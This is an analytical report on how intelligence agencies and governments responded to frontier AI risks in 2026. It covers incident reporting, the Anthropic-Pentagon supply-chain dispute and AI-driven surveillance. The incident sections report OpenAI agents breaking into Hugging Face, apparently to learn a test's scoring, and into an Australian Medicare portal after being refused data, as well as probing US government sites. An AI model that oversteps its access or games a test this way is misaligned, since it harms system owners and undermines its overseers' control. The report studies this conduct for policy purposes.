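This reporting system may turn out to be the force's most useful product. Companies are usually the first to know when their models misbehave, so a reliable flow of incident reports would give analysts a basis for strategic warning. It is not yet clear whether intelligence analysts will receive the reports or whether companies will have to file them. The charter raises the question of a legal duty to report, but the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account that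 Stan cites. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the leaders warned the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they did not say what the penalty would be.

Clayton's own priorities are espionage, cyber risk and staying ahead of other countries. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal. In his CNBC interview the day after the meeting, he named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as technically capable adversaries. Frudd reports that he said AI "amplifies" existing cyber risks and that the government was working to harden the country's digital infrastructure. He saw the October arrest of an OpenAI engineer as another reason to win the AI race. In June, the CIA's director had drawn much the same conclusion from comparing frontier models to nuclear weapons.

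Kupor has been more willing to talk about the companies' conduct. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said on 12 October that the government would not simply wait for laboratories to report that they had done their safety work. He suggested that independent auditors might report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify the findings. He opposed a general slowdown, arguing that America's adversaries would carry on anyway.

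For now, the administration plans to rely on existing laws. Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington for his first weeks as chairman. But among Democrats, Representative Lori Trahan said the force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Trahan's objection is hard to answer because the president created the force with a social media post, and he or a successor could end it just as easily.

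On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division and is the main point of contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the founding memorandum, which sets out officials' aim of stopping misuse of AI by foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud. Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open an investigation or seek charges in a case involving AI. This gives the FBI a more organised role in fighting misuse, but the arrangement is poorly suited to cases where a model causes harm without a criminal behind it.

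On 3 December members of the force met the six companies that had signed the Accord and agreed on dates. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CNA, gives the main dates. By 31 December 2026 each company should have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent board committee should aim to have met to review compliance.

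The meeting also produced a rare official judgement about AI. Officials and companies repeated "the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The White House did not name the source of the judgement, but the NSA is the agency most likely to have supplied it because it makes and breaks codes. The wording does not rule out a threat that is slower or confined to a few systems.

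### Does the force's mandate cover loss of control?

The force's mandate probably covers loss of control, at least in a mild form. One of the three subjects of the study it commissioned is "model control and accountability", listed separately from cybersecurity and biosecurity. In the Accord, the companies promised controls to prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. The December milestones are more explicit and require the companies to announce a process to "monitor the alignment of models" in critical areas to keep them from entering systems "in unexpected ways". This danger can arise without a hostile human, and the requirement implies that companies should already be watching for it.

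However, unauthorised access is very different from an AI system that people cannot stop. A company could meet the December milestones with good monitoring software and still have no plan for a model that had copied itself elsewhere. "Model control" might also refer to who may use or export a model. Neither Trump nor Clayton has publicly told the force to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. When Kupor discussed the difficulty of controlling increasingly capable systems, he said that safeguards would evolve along with the technology, but he gave no reason to think they would evolve fast enough.

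The tasks most closely related to loss of control have also gone to people outside the intelligence agencies. Scientific advisers will write the risk study, a Pentagon official is building the reporting system, and the companies will monitor their own models. Clayton, as DNI, could ask the National Intelligence Council for an estimate at any time, and he may have done so in secret. Publicly, he is responsible for a policy review due in February. If the review treats escape by an AI system as a separate danger and assigns an agency to watch for it, there will be much stronger evidence that American intelligence is responding to loss of control.

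### A proposal to collect intelligence on autonomy and deception

Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, drafted such an assignment as a proposed addition to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of fields, including cyberattacks, persuasion and self-improvement. Harrigan submitted it to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments members may debate. The proposal would then have to pass the House and survive negotiations with the Senate before it could bind any agency, and the filing, dated 16 June 2026, does not show whether it did.

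Harrigan wanted the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to define tiers of AGI that would "inform intelligence collection requirements", which are the questions that agencies must try to answer. The definitions would emphasise the capabilities that matter most for national security. Among these he lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, "model autonomy", "strategic deception" and the ability to help produce more powerful AI.

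A tier might describe a system that hides its abilities from the people testing it. Collectors could then look for signs that a Chinese laboratory had seen this behaviour in its own models, for example in an intercepted message between two engineers. Over time, the tiers could serve as a list of indicators for strategic warning, which the public orders to intelligence agencies lack.

The officer would also set up a cell of analysts to follow AI development in China and other rival countries. The cell would work with the Defense Intelligence Agency, the NSA and the CIA, and write a classified assessment at least once a year. A separate provision calls for war games about how AGI could cause a national security crisis, followed by plans for coordinating with AI developers and the operators of large computing clusters. Harrigan did not limit the war games to foreign AI, so they could include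 an American model that had escaped its developer.

He specified that at least half of the technical employees working on AGI would need a graduate degree or equivalent experience in a relevant field. An exchange programme would send staff to leading AI laboratories for at least 90 days at a time to keep their knowledge current. He did not give a budget for any of this.

The amendment would still direct most of the intelligence work at adversaries. The analysts' cell would study China's progress in AI and how to exploit weaknesses in its systems, and the yearly assessments would cover foreign military uses of AI. The Pentagon's AI staff would do most of the work on autonomy and deception in American models.

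## What agencies did when AI agents entered real systems

Governments have mostly asked intelligence agencies to deal with people who misuse or steal AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, entered or probed the computers of a company and several governments with no spy or criminal directing them. Three cases have drawn official attention: an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, a break-in at an Australian health statistics website, and a series of contacts with US government websites. These cases offer evidence on whether agencies notice such intruders, how quickly they hear about them, and what they do in response.

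### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents attacked it from 11 to 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI apparently did not find out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI published a technical report in August, as did the outside organisations METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack, which seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked. An analyst who tried to identify the attacker by motive could easily have gone wrong, because a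 spy would have wanted Hugging Face's secrets and a criminal its money.

The US government could have learned of the attack from Hugging Face's disclosure, five days after the attack began, if nobody had told it earlier. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* both mention the attack without naming an agency that detected or investigated it. Both are mainly about later incidents, so the omission is weak evidence that no agency did. The FBI may well have worked on the case privately, as it often does after a break-in at a company.

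Two official inquiries in Washington concern the companies. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Neither is well placed to find out what the NSA had seen. But Hawley could ask OpenAI when it first told any government agency about the breach, and the answer would fill the biggest gap in the public account.

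### The Australian Medicare portal

The July attack led OpenAI to begin reviewing what its models had done on the internet. It found that one of them had broken into an Australian government website on 18 June (19 June in Australia). The website was a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicines, and after it was denied some data on the portal, it broke in and opened non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, deleted data or kept a way back in.

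OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and told the Australian government on 10 September. ITPro reports that the company said it spent those 30 days "validating and investigating the facts". It sent its warning to an inbox where the public reports security flaws.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released at a senator's request. The email reached Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 am. The agency's security staff noticed it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. After the weekend they started testing whether the flaw was real, and confirmed it on 15 September. TechRadar reports that Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD)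 the same day.

ASD is Australia's counterpart to the NSA and GCHQ and also defends government networks. It officially learned of the break-in 89 days later, from the agency that had been broken into. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it about four days after ASD did. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays a BBC report, describes the news taking a similar route, from the national cyber security centre to a minister and then to the prime minister.

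The government may have had an earlier chance to learn of the break-in. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Marles is also the defence minister, responsible for ASD. By then, OpenAI had known of the break-in for about three weeks. Head Topics says only that the company had not "formally" informed the government, which leaves open whether Altman mentioned it to Marles.

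ASD had also just co-signed the Five Eyes statement of 22 June, which warned the public about AI and hacking (Insurance Business, *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning*, 2026). Four days before the statement, an AI agent had broken into an Australian government website. Nothing in the released timeline suggests that ASD knew of the break-in.

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took 54 days to notice the break-in and another 30 to report it, and the government then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office. Even nine days is slow by the government's own standard. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. At that speed, a hostile attacker could have used the flaw before anyone at Services Australia had opened the email.

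Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in on 24 September, Australian time. He said no personal information was believed to have leaked, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The emails show that government staff had worried OpenAI would announce the news before they were ready. Opposition spokesman Andrew Hastie complained the same day about the government's lack of transparency, according to 2GB's *'Why now?'* (2026).

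### Crime, cyber incident or loss of control

According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Albanese said ASD would assist a forensic investigation into, among other things, which other government systems the agent had affected. This puts ASD at action, the highest of the five levels of response, although it acted only after the damage was done. The investigation's purpose suggests that ASD did not yet fully know where the agent had been.

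Marles said the break-in raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, and a taskforce was to consider whether to refer the matter to the police. According to Head Topics, the Australian Federal Police later told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. By then, the prime minister had already described the intrusion to the international press. One likely reason for the hesitation is that hacking laws usually require a person to have intended the break-in, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have done so. Burke has said that Australia's criminal law needs to account for the actions of AI systems.

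In its official papers, the government treated the case mainly as a cyber incident. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a rapid review, and its *Terms of Reference* describe a model "undertaking mis-aligned activity", which resulted in "a cyber incident". The review covered reporting rules, coordination between agencies, the duties of AI companies, the criminal law and the security of government networks. It did not cover how OpenAI keeps its models under control as a separate subject.

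The break-in meets only a mild definition of loss of control. The agent acted without its operators' knowledge and against the portal's restrictions, but there is no sign that anyone tried and failed to stop it. The known damage is also far below the billion-dollar threshold that Apollo Research borrowed for serious cases. Still, the break-in differed from an ordinary cyber incident because a research assistant had turned to hacking, and better passwords and faster updates would not explain why. An agency that treats the case as a cybersecurity matter will probably repair the portal but learn little about the model.

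ASD helped carry out the review, along with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, so some of these bodies helped assess their own response. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November but withheld the findings and the report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The public therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers criticised ASD or found that it had seen something earlier.

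The main recommendation for future cases, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, is that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* explains that disclosure is currently entirely up to the companies. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* describes a stronger commitment than the recommendation, saying Australia "will make it mandatory" to report immediately when models go rogue. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) adds that the government's statement sets no deadline or penalty and does not define what counts as a model out of control. Without such a definition, a company could argue that it did not have to report an agent that merely ignored a refusal.

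Reviewers also recommended options for a new criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. It would apply to a company that did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm done by a model it developed. Police could then investigate a case like this one without having to find a person who meant to break in. A new regulator would evaluate models independently and could impose penalties. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027.

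A parliamentary committee in Sydney heard from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Infobae reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called his company's response insufficient and said it would support mandatory disclosure. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Infobae doesn't mention any evidence from ASD at the hearing. The committee was relying on the companies that built the AI agents to tell it whether others had entered Australian systems.

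Ministers' first account of the other sites was also too reassuring. Marles said that contacts with the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two state bodies appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. According to a later timeline in Information Age, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the institute before it turned to Medicare. Marles may have meant only that nothing private got out. But a warning analyst would want to know about a failed attempt, because it can show what an agent might do on a less protected site.

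### The US government websites

News of similar activity in the United States came the next day. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, which relays the New York Times, OpenAI's agents had acted unexpectedly on the websites of three federal bodies over the summer. One tried and failed to hack the Education Department's site for information from its civil rights office. Another used login details it had found online to get Census Bureau data that was already public. Others copied public data from the SEC, the financial regulator, to an online forum.

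Transluce, a research lab that examines AI systems, found the attempt on the Education Department. OpenAI confirmed the other two incidents, which it had found in the review it began after the Hugging Face attack. It said none of the three was a breach. It had notified the agencies "in recent weeks". The reports give no exact dates for the agents' activity or for the notices, so outsiders can't calculate the delay between them.

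The SEC said it was in contact with OpenAI and knew of no unauthorised access to non-public information. The Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, said the data was public, and the Education Department said its checks had found no effect on its site or databases. In the replies Hindustan Times reported, no agency claimed to have noticed the agents independently. That is understandable for the Census and SEC incidents, since a program collecting public data looks much like any other visitor. An attempted hack should be easier to spot, but government websites face crude attacks all the time, and few people would guess that an AI research assistant was behind one.

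Transluce's wider search found activity beyond the three incidents. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*, describes Transluce's finding that agents had looked for security flaws during routine tasks. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, a Russian summary of an Associated Press story, reports further activity involving the Justice Department and the sites of five states, including California and Texas. Transluce could not tie all of it to OpenAI. An intelligence agency with access to more network data might be able to, and this is one of the clearest ways it could help.

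CNN and The Insider mention no investigation by the NSA, the FBI or the civilian cyber agency CISA. Former officials had already warned in August about unintended intrusions by AI agents into government systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*). Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who co-chairs a congressional group on AI, told CNN that the contacts were "another example of a loss of human control". His description is more alarming than OpenAI's, but he was talking about how to train models and did not ask what the intelligence agencies had seen.

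The table counts days from the start of each incident.

| Case | Agents' activity | First known detection | Government learned | Public learned | Security or intelligence agency involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Disclosed by Hugging Face on 16 July (5 days), traced by OpenAI on 20 July (9 days) | By 16 July at the latest (5 days) | 16 July (5 days) | None named by CNN or ITPro |
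| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, 11 August (54 days) | Services Australia, 10 September (84 days); ASD, 15 September (89 days) | 24 September (98 days) | ASD, in the forensic investigation and the review |
| US government sites | Summer 2026, exact dates not given | OpenAI and Transluce, dates not given | In the weeks before 25 September (delay unknown) | 25 September (delay unknown) | None named by CNN or The Insider |

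### The channel between the United States and China

An agent from an American company could enter a Chinese government system, as one entered Australia's. Chinese officials might reasonably take it for an attack by the US government. The two countries have begun to prepare for such misunderstandings. Axios and Reuters reported that on 25 September, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement a day later.

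It is unclear whether either country's intelligence services have a part in the channel. Clayton would be an obvious person to involve on the American side, but Trump did not put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force until nine days after the announcement. Intelligence analysts would probably have to advise whoever answers the calls on whether to believe what they are told. A state caught spying could claim that one of its companies' AI agents had escaped, and the other side would need its own evidence to check the claim.

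The Medicare case also suggests a more basic weakness, which is that a government can pass on a warning only if it knows about the incident. OpenAI knew about the Australian break-in for 30 days before it told the government whose website its agent had entered. If the same had happened in China, American officials might have had nothing to say on the channel for a month, or might have sincerely denied a real intrusion. How well the channel works will therefore depend on each country's arrangements for getting reports from its own companies.

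### Did the agencies know?

The Australian evidence suggests that ASD depends on companies to tell it what their models have done. ASD heard of the break-in only after OpenAI had found it and Services Australia had confirmed the flaw. The other cases are broadly similar, in that the victim, the developer or a private laboratory made the discovery. This is partly because OpenAI has records of what its agents were doing and why, while an agency watching a network would at best see requests arriving at a website.

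ASD or the NSA may have seen more than they have said. Signals agencies collect a great deal of internet traffic and sometimes stay silent to protect their methods. In the Medicare case, though, this would mean that ASD left a flaw in a government website open for almost three months and let its own prime minister learn of the break-in from an email to a public inbox. That would be hard to reconcile with its duty to defend government networks. The possibility is harder to rule out for the United States, because the public has no comparable set of emails. The NSA reportedly had early access to Anthropic's newest models, but learning what those models can do would not reveal what another company's agents had recently done.

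A third explanation is that the incidents were too small to interest an intelligence agency. Marles called the impact of the Medicare break-in "relatively minor", and the agents on the Census and SEC sites obtained only public data. Size may explain why nobody was looking for such activity in June, but it does not explain Australia's later response, in which the prime minister raised the matter with Altman personally and ASD joined both the investigation and the review. The attack on Hugging Face was also much larger, and Altman called it the most severe event OpenAI had found. Small incidents can still be useful for strategic warning because they show what a more capable agent might do.

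Reporting has since become faster because of a change inside OpenAI. Kwon told the Australian committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off when they use the internet in unexpected ways. He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. That is down from 84 days, but reporting still depends on the alarm working and on OpenAI deciding to report.

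## How agencies weigh AI security against surveillance and their own use of AI

Intelligence agencies buy from AI companies and also assess the risks those companies create, and these roles can conflict. An agency that wants a powerful model quickly may accept inadequate testing, or resent a supplier that limits how the model can be used. In 2026 such limits led to a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, whose agencies include the NSA.

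### How AI changes surveillance

Agencies gather far more material than their staff can read or listen to, and AI helps at every stage of dealing with it.

1. Collection. An agency intercepts messages, buys data or copies public posts. If software can examine everything later, the agency has more reason to keep material that nobody would have had time to look at.
2. Transcription and translation. Software turns speech into text, recognises the speaker and translates the words. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, writes that an NSA programme automates speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages. Analysts can then concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepted communications.
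3. Linking. Software works out that a phone number, a bank account and a face on a camera belong to the same person, and whom that person knows. It works best if an agency stores all its records in compatible forms.
4. Ranking. A model scores messages or people, and analysts start with the highest scores.

Ranking can do the most harm to innocent people, because plotters are rare. Suppose a model scores ten million people, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and flags all 100 but only one in every thousand of the others. Analysts would receive about 10,100 names, and roughly 99 per cent of those people would be innocent. The model would still help analysts decide where to look first, but its flag alone would be very weak grounds for an arrest.

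Automated analysis matters even if the law on collection stays the same, because a shortage of staff used to protect most people whose communications an agency held. If an agency lawfully holds a million hours of recorded calls, a linguist who gets through 1,500 hours a year would need more than 660 years to listen to them all. Its staff can therefore listen to only a tiny part. Good transcription software lets the agency search all of the calls, even though legislators have not voted to give it more power.

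In a November 2026 letter to Congress, more than two dozen advocacy groups wrote that AI makes it cheaper and easier to analyse Americans' data at scale and so reveal their "habits, associations, and beliefs" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*). Automation could also protect privacy, since software that discards irrelevant calls means no stranger has to listen to them. The effect on privacy depends largely on whether the rules treat a machine's reading of a message as a search.

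### The CIA's AI co-workers

The CIA has used AI to write an intelligence report without human involvement, the first of its kind according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, expects all of the agency's analytic platforms to have "AI co-workers" within two years. He considers AI vital to keeping an intelligence lead over China.

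Semafor's short April item does not give the report's subject or any measure of its accuracy. If the report only summarised foreign news, it would be a modest achievement, because the CIA already has a system, OSIRIS, that summarises public sources and answers analysts' questions about them. Assessing a foreign leader's intentions would be much more impressive, and much harder to check.

Ellis envisions systems that draft reports, find patterns in large datasets, test conclusions and point out threats. According to The Cipher Brief, analysts are already experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI output. It is not yet clear how much confidence analysts should place in a model's judgement, or how readers should distinguish it from a human analyst's. American analysts have to explain their sources and weigh alternatives, and a fluent AI draft can appear to meet these requirements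 when it does not.

The agency has also sped up its purchasing. In the June speech in which he compared frontier models to nuclear weapons, Ratcliffe said the CIA used to take up to 24 months to acquire a new technology for the whole agency, plus at least nine more for a security assessment. The agency now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months, according to the text the CIA published. He counted nearly 400 acquisitions in half a year but did not say how many involved AI. The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency’s tech approach* reports that the agency had roughly achieved the six-month target, which goes further than the speech.

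Ratcliffe did not say whether the six months include the security assessment. If they do, the CIA has to fit an assessment that used to take at least nine months, plus the rest of the process, into six. Some of the old delay was probably just bureaucracy, and slow purchases can leave an agency relying on outdated software. But the security assessment might reveal that a model leaks secrets or behaves strangely when it has access to other tools.

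He plans to take "smart risks", experiment and correct the agency's course along the way. This should work well for a translation tool, because an analyst who knows the language will soon notice its mistakes. It works less well for an AI agent with access to classified networks, because the first mistake could be serious. OpenAI took 54 days to notice that its agent had broken into the Australian Medicare portal.

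Ratcliffe also described an "aggressive data sprint" to standardise the CIA's data and integrate its holdings. He presented this as an improvement in technology, not surveillance, but linking data requires this groundwork. The sprint is part of a wider reorganisation in which he turned the Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which focuses on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. He has also opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships to give companies a single point of contact.

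### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how the relationship broke down. By January 2026 Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence, for offensive cyber operations and for some intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do nor technically prevent it.

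These terms caused no trouble at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while planning to put Claude on a new platform called GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

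Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued his case in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He did not think Claude was reliable enough to control lethal weapons on its own, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law does not address. Anthropic also feared that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

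The Pentagon objected to a private company having any say over military operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Michael later said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on a phone call to a company during an operation. Elected governments, not companies, also normally decide what their armed forces may do.

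The disagreement about surveillance is over whether "lawful" is a strong enough limit. American agencies can legally buy location records about people in the United States, and a capable model could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. Anthropic would probably call that mass surveillance, while the Pentagon could call it lawful. The court order shows that the Pentagon wanted to decide for itself whether to do something like this, but not that it planned to.

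### The ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems. Or he might obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Declaring Anthropic a danger is hard to reconcile with forcing it to supply Claude on the grounds that it is indispensable.

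Amodei announced on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Agencies including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began cutting off access to Claude.

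The formal designation came on 3 March. Michael justified it in a four-page memorandum, where he wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He called the company hostile and cited its conduct in the press. The next morning, he emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

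In his memorandum, Michael warned of a "black box" with hidden biases and backdoors. AI safety researchers have a similar worry, that a model may have dangerous tendencies nobody has found. But this worry applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings people cannot inspect. The memorandum is therefore weak evidence of whether the Pentagon takes such dangers seriously, because Michael raised them against only one company, which was asking for more caution.

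### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. On 26 March, Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as saying that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. On 8 April, however, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case.

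| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, by two votes to one |
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the supplier might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
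| Why the government acted, in the judges' view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |

The laws' different wording explains much of the split. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the Washington majority accepted that Anthropic had probably meant no harm, but held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. The majority found that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to do certain tasks. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

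The courts also disagreed about the facts. Lin noted that the two prohibitions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that Hegseth first threatened the designation after newspapers had reported the dispute. The Washington majority replied, in effect, that the Pentagon had tolerated years of public advocacy by Anthropic and acted only once the company rejected its terms. Both accounts fit the dates, and the refusal is difficult to separate from the criticism because Anthropic's final refusal was a public statement.

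Lin permanently blocked the designation under the military procurement law but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reports. She also ruled against most of the agencies that had cut Anthropic off, but not against those that had done nothing or taken only interim steps. The other designation remains in effect, so the Pentagon can bar its contractors from using Claude in their government work.

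On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision as of late November.

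### The NSA and Mythos

The government kept working with Anthropic throughout the dispute. The company briefed senior officials on Mythos before giving anyone outside the company access, and in April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with the White House. According to news reports that Lin cites, the NSA began deploying Mythos around the same time. If those reports are right, an agency inside the Pentagon adopted Anthropic's newest model weeks after the Pentagon's head declared the company a threat to national security.

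The reports do not establish what the NSA used Mythos for. Anthropic offered the model for defensive cybersecurity, and an agency has to try a hacking model to learn how dangerous it is. Such use would be consistent with concern about catastrophic risk, but it is much harder to reconcile with a sincere belief that Anthropic might sabotage its own software.

### What the dispute means for safety work

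The Washington ruling may discourage training that makes models safer. AI companies train their models to refuse help with biological weapons, for example, and this training also changes what the product will do. National Law Review warns that the government could now treat ordinary commercial features as supply-chain risks, including a software company's ability to send updates. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought officials could designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions they disliked.

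Seventeen former national security officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, have urged the full court to reconsider. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argue that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to such a designation. Several served Democratic presidents, but the group also includes people who served Republican ones.

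The danger is real but easy to overstate. A defence secretary must still find that the exclusion is necessary for national security, and the ruling does not order anyone to remove a safeguard. The Pentagon has no obvious reason to object when a model refuses to help a terrorist. It is more likely to object to refusals that interfere with its own work, and a cautious company might respond by giving the government a version of its model with fewer restrictions than the public one.

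Michael is now building the Super Intelligence Force's system for incident reports from laboratories. He knows the companies well, but an executive who remembers that he treated public criticism as a sign of hostility may hesitate to tell him about an embarrassing failure, which is the kind of report analysts need.

### Section 702

The best-known legal limit on American surveillance is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008. It lets the NSA and other agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without individual warrants. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners, and officials can search for those messages later. Critics want a judge to approve such searches first.

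Section 702 expired in June 2026 after months of failed negotiations. In April a group of legislators from both parties held out for at least a warrant requirement for the FBI, and Congress agreed only to a ten-day extension (Guariglia (2026), in *Keep Pushing*). Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* describes the later votes. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the law until 2029. The House bill included monthly ODNI reviews of every FBI search for an American's information and criminal penalties for deliberate violations, but it did not require a warrant. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill.

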